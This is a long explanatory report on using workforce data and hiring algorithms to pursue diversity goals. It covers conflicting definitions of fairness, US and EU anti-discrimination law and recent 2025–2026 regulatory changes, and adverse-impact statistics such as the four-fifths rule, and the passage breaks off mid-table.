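# Using workforce data and algorithms for diversity goals in hiring, pay and promotion: evidence and risks

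## What workforce analytics is and what a diversity goal can mean

Workforce analytics, also called people analytics or HR analytics, is the use of data about applicants and employees to describe, predict or guide personnel decisions. Employers use it to plan staffing, reduce turnover and choose among applicants. Many also use it to find and try to narrow differences between groups, such as men and women, in hiring, pay, promotion and retention. People disagree about whether this works, and some object to employers pursuing group outcomes at all.

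Most of the data comes from routine administration. An employer holds applications, interview scores, job titles, grades, salaries, performance ratings, training records and the date each person left. Some employers collect far more. *Promise versus reality* (McCartney and Fu, 2022) describes employers that track movements by Bluetooth, record who talks to whom and use facial recognition software to read moods. A large amount of data is not necessarily good data. The paper also cites a Deloitte survey of more than 10,000 business and HR leaders, in which only 8% of the HR leaders felt confident using the data they had.

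Employers put these records to three main uses:

- They describe group differences, for example by counting how many of the analysts and how many of the managers are women.
- They predict what will happen to individuals, such as who is likely to resign within a year.
- They generate recommendations: whom to interview, whose pay to review, whom to train for management.

In *The role of human resource analytics in enhancing organisational performance and decision-making*, Siby and Patel (2026) add a diagnostic use, which is to search for the causes of a pattern such as high turnover.

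A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past records and then applies to new people. The label is the past outcome that the model predicts. Anderson, Bjarnadóttir and Ross, in *There Are No Colorblind Models in a Colorful World*, built an example from the records of the US Veterans Administration's IT department, which had about 5,800 employees, roughly three quarters of them men. Their label was promotion within a year, meaning a raise of more than 10% together with a higher pay grade. About 7% of staff had been promoted by this definition. The model left out gender and gave better odds of promotion to employees who were younger, more educated and in lower grades. They then used it to nominate a tenth of the staff for an imaginary management course.

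### A short history

Maryland Smith, the University of Maryland's business school, traces workforce analytics to *The Principles of Scientific Management*, the 1911 book in which Frederick Taylor applied engineering methods to managing people. In *Past as prologue*, Birnbaum and Somers find that Taylor's system and present-day HR analytics share concepts and methods. According to *Driving business value through people analytics* (Bottesch, Schwenke and colleagues, 2025), accountants and psychologists also contributed. In the 1960s, accounting scholars built models to show the value of a firm's employees in its financial reports. From the 1980s, new software gave more people access to personnel data. The name "people analytics" became popular in the early 2000s, when Google used it for a department.

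Counting employees by race and sex has a separate origin, in civil rights law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to enforce its employment provisions. According to the EEOC's history page, Title VII of the Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, sex, colour, religion and national origin. A protected group is one defined by such a trait. The list of protected traits varies with the law. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) count six in European Union directives, including age, disability and sexual orientation, which other US statutes or court rulings cover only in part.

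Title VII also requires employers to keep records relevant to whether they have discriminated. Under that authority, the EEOC issued a regulation in 1966 requiring certain employers to report their staff by job category, sex and race or ethnicity, according to a supporting statement from the agency. Companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 must sort their workers into ten broad job categories each year, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The US Census Bureau's *About the Equal Employment Opportunity Tabulation* describes the usual external benchmark for these counts, a set of tables with roots in the early 1970s that give the make-up of the labour market by area and occupation.

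On 21 July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the reporting duty, on the grounds that the data is unnecessary for enforcement and too expensive to collect. The proposed rule (EEOC, 2026) was open for comment until 24 August.

### One employee, from application to exit

Employers make a series of personnel decisions about each employee, and data can inform every one. The example here is Joan Petty, an invented employee who becomes a claims analyst at an insurance company. All the tools described below appear in the survey by Fabris and colleagues.

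- Before Joan applies, an advertising platform decides whether to show her the vacancy. Anderson and colleagues describe a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and engineering that reached more men than women. Young women were the more expensive audience, and the algorithm was buying the most views for the money.
- Joan applies, and a recruiter decides whether to look at her closely. Software may extract her skills from her résumé and rank her against the others, or score a questionnaire, a game or a recorded video interview.
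- After interviews the company decides whether to make an offer and how much to pay. Some tools estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given package.
- Joan's manager rates her work and decides which tasks and training she gets.
- When a senior post opens, the company decides whether to promote her, sometimes from a shortlist that a succession-planning tool has drawn up.
- A turnover model flags Joan as likely to leave, and the company decides whether to try to keep her. The same information can serve the opposite purpose. In a 2023 survey of 300 HR leaders at US companies, 98% said that software and algorithms would assist them with layoffs that year.
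- Joan resigns after four years. Her length of service goes into the records, where it may become part of the label for the next screening model.

That last step creates a feedback loop, because decisions about Joan shape the data used to make decisions about people like her. Fairness is also hard to judge from any single stage. Fabris and colleagues point out that the whole process can be unfair to job seekers even if the outcomes at every stage are fair.

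### Three goals that can conflict

An employer that announces a diversity goal may mean any of three things. It may want candidates with the same job-related qualifications to have the same chance, whatever their group. It may want to equalise selection rates, so that the same share of each group's candidates passes a given stage. Or it may want a protected group to make up a target share of recruits or staff, perhaps matching the group's share of the local labour market in census tables.

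Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to an employer for 60 posts. On a skills test, 100 of the men and 20 of the women pass. Women hold 40% of similar jobs in the region, and the employer has taken that figure as its target. Each goal leads to a different set of hires:

| Goal | Men hired | Women hired | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
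| Treat like candidates alike | 50 | 10 | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| Equalise selection rates | 40 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Reach a 40% target share | 36 | 24 | 18% | 24% | 40% |

To treat similar candidates alike, the employer gives each of the 120 people who passed a 50% chance of a post. To equalise selection rates, it must hire every woman who passed but only 40 of the 100 men who did. To meet the target share, it must hire 24 women, but only 20 passed, so it hires four women who failed the test and rejects 64 men who passed.

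The more than 20 measures that Fabris and colleagues catalogue also include one for each goal. The true positive rate, the share of qualified candidates who succeed, is 50% for both sexes in the first row of the table, but 40% for men and 100% for women in the second. The difference in selection rates is 15 percentage points in the first row and zero in the second. The measure for a target share is skew, the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the desired share. It is ln(0.167/0.40), or about −0.88, in the first row and zero in the third. No set of hires from these applicants satisfies all three measures at once. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* shows similar conflicts in an illustrative dataset and offers a 12-statement survey to find out which definition of fairness the people affected prefer.

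The conflict would disappear with different numbers. If men and women had passed the test at the same rate, even chances for everyone who passed would have given equal selection rates on average. If women had made up 40% of applicants, equal selection rates would have met the target. An employer can therefore try to change who applies, or change the test. The test deserves scrutiny in any case, because the approach in the first row treats similar candidates alike only if equal results mean equal ability. Equal results don't mean equal ability if the test rewards experience that earlier employers denied to women.

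These goals can also conflict with accuracy. Econlib's *The Fairness Trilemma in Hiring* argues that a firm cannot fully achieve efficiency, representation and neutral rules at the same time. It uses the example of Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which marked down women applying for technical jobs. Amazon could have kept the tool and accepted unequal outcomes, constrained it and accepted weaker predictions, or let people override it, but it dropped the tool instead. The conflict is not always so severe. LinkedIn re-ranked its search results so that the gender mix at the top matched the mix among everyone who met the recruiter's requirements, and the online experiment that Fabris and colleagues cite found no significant loss of usefulness. LinkedIn based its target on people who already qualified, so the target was much less demanding than the 40% in the earlier example.

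### Three views of the practice

People who think analytics can correct human bias point to how human recruiters behave. In field experiments that sent employers otherwise identical applications, Black applicants heard back less often than white ones. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, and recruiters short of time pass over unusual profiles that software could consider. An analyst can also measure and remove bias in a formula. When Anderson and colleagues added gender to their Veterans Administration model, they found that men had 23% higher odds of promotion than similar women. They raised the women's scores to offset the difference, and the model then nominated 9.3% of women and 10.1% of men. This correction depends on their assumption that bias, rather than some unrecorded factor, explained the gap.

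Others expect analytics to reproduce past inequality, because a model learns what counts as success from past decisions. Men had dominated Amazon's technical jobs, so its tool favoured signs that an applicant was male and penalised phrases like "women's chess team". Deleting gender from the data does not solve this, since other variables carry the same information. Some vendors train their software to predict the scores that human reviewers would have given, so it also learns the reviewers' prejudices. On this view, the computer makes matters worse by giving old judgements what Anderson and colleagues call a "veneer of objectivity". They share this view but still favour using models, provided that someone tests and corrects them.

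A third group objects to the goal more than to the tool. They argue that if fairness is owed to individuals, an employer wrongs a candidate who passed the test but lost his place to meet a percentage target. In *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Poe (2023) argues that technical fixes for group disparities often depart from the principle of equal treatment, and that commercial hiring systems already contain them. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, objects to record-keeping too, and said before the July 2026 vote that demographic reports "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against, replied that the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers". Collecting these figures does not oblige employers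 to hire by group, and the EEOC has used the reports to guide its investigations. Lucas's argument depends on how employers respond to the numbers, which is a question of fact.

### How much of the promise researchers have tested

Vendors and consultants promise large benefits from workforce analytics. Bottesch and colleagues quote success stories of an 80% rise in recruiting efficiency and a 25% rise in business productivity. They also cite surveys in which many organisations had not got beyond simple reporting.

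McCartney and Fu reviewed research on people analytics to compare its promise with reality. Their search of five databases returned 2,725 items, of which 46 were relevant, peer-reviewed articles in ranked journals from 2011 to 2021. They coded the passages that took a positive or negative position on the state of the field. Missing evidence of impact came up in 54% of the articles, and doubts about whether HR departments had the skills, data and technology in 52%. These percentages measure how often scholars raised a complaint, not how often projects failed. Most of the favourable evidence consisted of case studies, many of them from practitioners. McCartney and Fu conclude that people analytics is "nothing more than an organizational myth" until research links it to results for teams or whole organisations.

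Later reviews have not overturned this harsh verdict on the lack of evidence. Belizon et al. (2023) analysed 103 papers and found that more data and more sophisticated statistics were in use, but a measurable effect on HR and business outcomes had largely yet to be shown. Siby and Patel are more favourable, concluding from 68 studies published between 2010 and 2025 that analytics improves performance where the culture, governance and digital systems are ready for it. However, most of those studies were surveys, which can show that firms with better analytics report better results but not which caused which. Few studies followed organisations over time or ran experiments, and a single reviewer chose which papers to include.

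All these reviews mainly concern business performance, which an employer could improve without becoming fairer. Fabris and colleagues found the literature on hiring bias split between enthusiasts and pessimists, with no agreement on whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than low-tech alternatives, or which kinds can be. They advise employers to consider who applies and how people fare once hired, as well as selection rates.

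## Setting a goal the law allows

US law treats the three goals in the skills-test example differently. An employer may always try to give equally qualified candidates the same chance. It may also look for the causes of unequal selection rates, though federal officials now dispute how far it may go in response. It is almost never allowed to hire or reject a particular person to reach a target share. European law is slightly less strict about this. Several US states and cities also have their own rules for hiring software.

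### Two ways to break Title VII

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, even without a hostile motive. An employer that rejects a man to raise women's share of the staff has treated him differently because of his sex.

Disparate impact covers neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient job-related justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither had much to do with performance in the jobs, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under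 Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, a case now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

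Both doctrines apply to the earlier example, in which 50% of men and 20% of women passed a skills test. Women who failed could claim disparate impact, and the employer would have to show that the test measures a skill the job requires. If the employer hired four of those women to reach its 40% target, men who had passed could claim disparate treatment.

New Haven, Connecticut, faced this dilemma in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In the city's exam for promotion to fire lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The ten highest scorers, the only people eligible for the eight vacancies, were all white. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and high-scoring firefighters sued. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment. To justify its decision, the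 city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost the suit it feared, and unequal pass rates alone did not provide one. The Court left employers free to consider how to make a test fair to all groups while they are designing it.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman alleged that her employer had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and then given her old post to a gay man. Some appeals courts had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, so white and male plaintiffs who challenge a diversity programme face the same standard as anyone else.

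### Six uses of demographic data, from safest to riskiest

Monitoring outcomes carries the least risk, because counting who passes each stage involves no decision about any candidate. The law can also require it. In June 2026 the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of applicant record-keeping under the federal selection guidelines until June 2029, according to a notice from the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). Employers may keep collecting demographic data for now, and employees may decline to provide it, according to Foley & Lardner's *With the EEOC Poised to End EEO-1 Reporting, What's Next for Employers?* The law firm Littler points out that state and local reporting duties would survive a federal repeal. But an employer that finds a large gap and ignores it has created evidence for a plaintiff, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one factor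 from which a court may infer intent.

Widening recruitment is also low-risk if everyone can apply and the employer assesses all applications the same way. The employer might advertise in more places, visit more colleges or drop a degree requirement that the job doesn't need. An internship open to only one race or sex is riskier because it excludes everyone else. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* advises employers to consider race- and sex-neutral alternatives.

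An employer may have a choice between two tests that predict performance equally well, one of which produces a smaller gap between groups. The third step of a disparate-impact case gives the employer a reason to choose the test with the smaller gap, and *Ricci* permits it to consider such gaps at the design stage. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination when an employer takes them to alter its racial balance. Yet it also treats refusal to adopt an equally effective test with less impact as possible evidence of discrimination. An employer is safest if it compares the tests before anyone takes them and records job-related reasons for its choice. *Ricci* makes changing the test much harder to defend once candidates have their scores.

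Balancing shortlists is contested. Some employers require every shortlist to include at least one woman or one minority candidate. If the employer meets this requirement by interviewing an extra person, nobody obviously loses a place, but on a list of fixed length, the reserved place excludes someone because of race or sex. LinkedIn's re-ranking of search results by gender has the same problem because moving one candidate up the page pushes another down. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a job transfer, the Supreme Court required only "some harm" to the terms of employment, which makes it easier to sue over smaller disadvantages.

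Section 703(l) of Title VII, added in 1991, bars employers from altering the results of employment-related tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported each candidate's rank within his or her own racial group. The section has no exception for good motives, so the employer in the example could not set a lower pass mark for women. Anderson and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they raised women's scores in their Veterans Administration model. Whether a model's prediction counts as an "employment related test" is unsettled, but an employer that adds points by sex is taking a serious risk. Methods that change a model during its development raise harder questions, which this report discusses alongside those methods.

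Using group membership as a tie-break or quota carries the most risk. Two old Supreme Court decisions still allow it in narrow circumstances:

- In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court let Kaiser Aluminum reserve half the places on a training programme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local labour force.
- In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it let a California county count sex as one factor when it promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75.

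Such a plan must correct past discrimination or an imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, must be temporary and flexible, and must not unnecessarily harm other employees. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) explains that only the Supreme Court can decide whether the two cases remain good law. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have undercut them, and says that wanting a diverse workforce is no defence. An employer that sets a quota today is relying on two precedents that the present Court might overturn.

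### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has abolished disparate impact under Title VII. The changes so far come from the executive branch, and some are still proposals.

- In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The order governs what agencies do and leaves the statute as it was.
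- On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it.
- On 29 June the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and the EEOC (2026) announced the decision the next day. This change is final. It took effect on publication on 6 July, without public comment. DirectEmployers (2026) explains the practical loss: employers can no longer defend new affirmative action plans by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.
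- In July the federal government's personnel office, OPM, issued an interim final rule removing the selection guidelines from its own hiring regulations.
- On 21 July the EEOC proposed ending its demographic reports, which typically cover more than 50 million employees, according to Olson and Savage. No final rule had appeared by early December. However, the agency had not opened the 2026 collection in May as expected, as Greene reports.
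- In October the EEOC revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.
- Also in October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the selection guidelines themselves, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The last proposal, to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, matters most to anyone who builds or audits a screening tool. The guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to measure adverse impact and how to validate a test by showing that it relates to the job. They are also the source of the four-fifths rule, a rough test for adverse impact. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.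 No final rule had appeared by early December. Withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines, and it would not remove the three-step test from Title VII.

In addition to the complaints about cost and usefulness described earlier, the EEOC argues that demographic reports may be unconstitutional because they make employers classify workers by race without any allegation of wrongdoing. Under the proposal to end the reports, the agency would still request records from individual employers while investigating complaints. Opponents reply that it would then be unable to see patterns nobody has complained about. The law firm Jackson Lewis expects that opponents could challenge a final rule in court. In an earlier dispute, a federal judge overturned the first Trump administration's suspension of pay-data reporting because the government had not given a reasoned explanation.

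### Is disparate-impact law itself discriminatory?

The government's case starts from the principle, which few lawyers dispute, that it may not push private employers into racial discrimination it could not practise itself. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so almost every employer could face a disparate-impact claim. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the employer then has to justify the requirement with a technical study. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study alone. Many employers can't afford this, or can't be sure that a court would accept the result. The cheapest protection is to balance the results across groups, which means making decisions by race. New Haven did so in *Ricci*, and people who had done nothing wrong lost promotions.

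The Supreme Court has raised similar concerns. In 1989, it warned that liability based on raw statistics would leave many employers with no practical option except quotas. In a 2015 housing case, it said disparate-impact liability without safeguards would raise "serious constitutional questions". In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case, it limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

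The Office draws three limits on disparate impact claims from these cases. An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and must also identify an alternative that works equally well, including on cost. On this reading, disparate impact is a way to uncover hidden intent and no longer guards against barriers that an employer created by accident.

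The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied in an essay for *Texas Law Review Online*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office's claim that the doctrine requires racial proportionality contradicts the text of Title VII, and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. In their view, the conflict with equal protection is manufactured, and Congress had the power to remove arbitrary barriers, intended or not. A group of former EEOC leaders, whose statement Husch Blackwell summarises, adds that the Office relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

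The Office is right that disparate-impact law gives employers a reason to watch their racial numbers. But *Ricci*, a well-known case about one fire department, is thin evidence of how often this leads employers to discriminate. The case also shows that disparate-treatment law can stop an employer that goes too far, although the Office replies that the pressure remains even when a court later corrects the result.

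The Office's reading of the statute is harder to defend. The Office lists high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, but the Court rejected such a requirement in *Griggs*, along with a testing requirement. It argues that the facts of *Griggs* suggested hidden intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court decided the case on the basis that there was no discriminatory intent, and Congress later adopted the doctrine without adding an intent requirement.

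Employers still have to plan for both outcomes. The EEOC is unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases, but applicants can sue on their own and states can enforce their own laws. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that future legal challenges to the doctrine will use the Office's arguments. The former EEOC leaders warn that employers that stop validating their tools, including AI tools, may lose private suits.

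### Can an applicant sue the software company?

Most employers buy their screening software, and Title VII mainly regulates employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether the supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that he alleges used its software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers hand the job of rejecting applicants to another company, that company can be responsible under anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

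*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Judge Lin widened the case in a further ruling on 22 June 2026. She held that California law could apply to Workday's conduct at its headquarters there, even when the applicant and the job were elsewhere. She also let stand a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxy variables for disability, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

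These rulings establish that a vendor may have to answer such claims, but not that Workday's software discriminated. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The age claim is partly protected from the dispute over Title VII because it rests on a separate statute that the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left alone. An employer that buys a tool may still be liable, along with the vendor.

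### City and state rules for hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It applies when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no passing score, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

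Few employers appear to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 reports and 13 notices. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers are exempt from the law or ignoring it, because some may not use such software and each employer decides for itself whether its tool assists human judgement enough for the law to apply.

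The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city had received only two complaints in about two years. A system that depends on complaints works badly when applicants don't know that software assessed them. City officials had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

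Three states have taken different approaches:

- Illinois has, since 1 January 2026, prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. They may not use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, and must tell workers when AI is used in decisions such as hiring and promotion.
- California has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested for bias. Separate privacy rules require notices and, in some cases, an opt-out from January 2027.
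- Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. After postponing it, legislators replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law centred on notice, explanation and human review, due to start on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois rule is the most relevant to the federal dispute. Even if the Supreme Court adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, an employer using AI in Illinois could still be liable under state law for the AI's effects.

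### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies software for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring as high-risk in most cases. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to keep logs, tell workers and candidates about the system and assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025 and covers the mood-reading cameras mentioned earlier.

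Testing for bias usually requires data on the trait concerned, but EU privacy law restricts the processing of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, apply strong security, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not restricted categories, so the ordinary privacy rules apply to them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

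Being allowed to measure bias does not entitle an employer to favour a candidate, so Poe's objection that technical corrections may themselves breach equal treatment still applies. EU law does allow some tie-breaks. In *Marschall* (1997), the European Court of Justice allowed a German state to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented, provided that it considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the court rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. The employer in the earlier example could sometimes use sex to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, but could not hire the four women who had failed the test in place of men who had passed.

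## Measuring who is selected

Before trying to narrow a hiring gap, an employer has to find out whether it has one. The standard method comes from the Uniform Guidelines. Employers will need its arithmetic even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, because plaintiffs and New York City's auditors also use it.

### Testing one job

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives a four-step calculation, to which analysts commonly add a significance test:

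1. Count each group's applicants for the job. An applicant is anyone who has expressed an interest in being considered. People who withdraw voluntarily drop out of the count.
2. Divide the number selected from each group by its number of applicants. This is the selection rate.
3. Divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. This is the impact ratio.
4. See whether any impact ratio is below 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a lower ratio usually indicates adverse impact.
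5. Calculate whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.

Suppose 400 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group apply for Job A, and the employer selects 200 of the majority applicants and 35 of the minority applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the minority group's impact ratio is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

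The usual significance test is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, 235/500, or 0.47. The top of the fraction is the gap, 0.15. The bottom, about 0.056, is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same prospects. That makes z about 2.7. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. It would produce a gap as large as Job A's about 0.7% of the time.

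Under the guidelines, an employer tests the whole selection process for a job first, and usually examines separate stages only if the overall result is bad. The whole process can fail even when every stage passes, because impact ratios multiply. If a group's ratio is 0.9 at the résumé screen, the test and the interview, each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which fails. A good overall result doesn't protect an employer from a claim about a single stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a promotion test even though the employer had ended up promoting a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones.

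The choice of benchmark group can also affect whether a gap is detected. Mitratech, a compliance software company, gives an example in which 100 people compete for 36 posts. Three of the applicants are Native American, and their selection rate is the highest, at 67%. They are more than 2% of applicants, so they qualify as the benchmark under the guidelines. No other group then shows a significant shortfall, because a comparison with three people can't establish much. Mitratech warns that this can hide a real gap between white applicants and another group. An employer can guard against this by also comparing each group with the largest one.

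### Why a pass or a fail is not conclusive

A ratio below 0.8 can occur by chance. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agency would not assume adverse impact from such numbers unless the pattern continued over time. The rule makes no allowance for sampling error, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out, so small samples can easily fall below 0.8 by chance.

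Significance tests have the opposite weakness of often missing real gaps in small samples. For example, Black candidates passed the New Haven firefighters' exam at 54% of the white rate, far below four-fifths, but z was 1.93, just short of significance. For Hispanic candidates, z was about 2.5, which is significant. Few people would conclude that the exam was a problem only for Hispanic candidates. The z-test is also an approximation. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability directly and, according to DCI Consulting, is generally more accurate for small samples.

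DCI Consulting (2014) warns that even a 1% difference in selection rates will be statistically significant if the applicant pool is big enough. Rates of 50% and 51% differ significantly once each group has about 19,000 applicants. The employer then has to decide whether the difference matters in practice, which no formula can settle.

An impact ratio that satisfies the four-fifths rule can also conceal a serious difference. Suppose that rejecting everyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The ratio is always close to one when nearly everyone in both groups passes. The EEOC used this example to explain why it would treat such a policy as having adverse impact despite the ratio. *The Four-Fifths Rule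 for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) finds that the rule is simple to calculate but has many ambiguities in its definition and use. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that courts have not always found the rule appropriate, and suggests finding out whether a software vendor relied on it alone.

Neither test takes account of qualifications. In the earlier skills-test example, equalising selection rates gives a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, although women who passed are more likely to be selected than men who passed. Giving everyone who passed the same chance produces a ratio of 0.40. A failing ratio is a reason to examine whether the selection method relates to the job, but it doesn't show whether it does.

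### Choosing the comparison pool

Vining, McPhillips and Boardman reviewed statistical evidence in Canadian and US discrimination cases and identified the two central issues as whether the comparison is appropriate and whether the difference is practically significant. The choice of comparison can determine the result even before the calculation begins.

Take the employer from the earlier example that hired 40 of 200 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. Women hold 40% of similar jobs in the region. Suppose they also make up 25% of the employer's current staff. Women are a third of the new recruits, which supports three different conclusions:

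| Comparison pool | Women's share of the pool | What the hires suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 33% | No gap |
| Local labour market | 40% | Four women too few |
| Current staff | 25% | Five women more than the staff mix would imply |

All three figures are correct, but they bear on different decisions. The comparison with applicants tests how the employer chose among them, but it can't detect earlier problems, such as an advertisement that few women saw or a reputation that put them off applying. The labour market comparison can reveal such problems, but it may also count people who don't want the job or lack the skills. The comparison with current staff measures whether the workforce is changing. It is a poor test of fair hiring, since an employer that had always excluded women would get a good result as soon as it hired a few. For promotions, however, the right comparison is usually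 with the employees eligible to move up.

Successful recruitment can make the applicant figures look worse. Suppose an employer receives applications from 200 men and 50 women and hires 20% of each group, or 40 men and 10 women. The next year it advertises more widely, and 150 women apply, many with less experience. It again hires 40 of 200 men, but this time it hires 20 women. The number of women hired has doubled, but their selection rate has fallen to 13% and their impact ratio from 1.0 to 0.67. Under the four-fifths section of the guidelines published by the EEOC (1978), a large difference in selection rates may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical, and a small difference may count if the employer has discouraged a group from applying.

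### Pooling jobs can hide a gap or create one

Suppose the employer with Job A also recruits for Job B, which is easier to get. Most majority applicants want Job A and most minority applicants want Job B.

| | Majority selected | Minority selected | Minority rate ÷ majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 124 of 200 (62%) | 1.03 |
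| Both jobs pooled | 260 of 500 (52%) | 159 of 300 (53%) | 1.02 |

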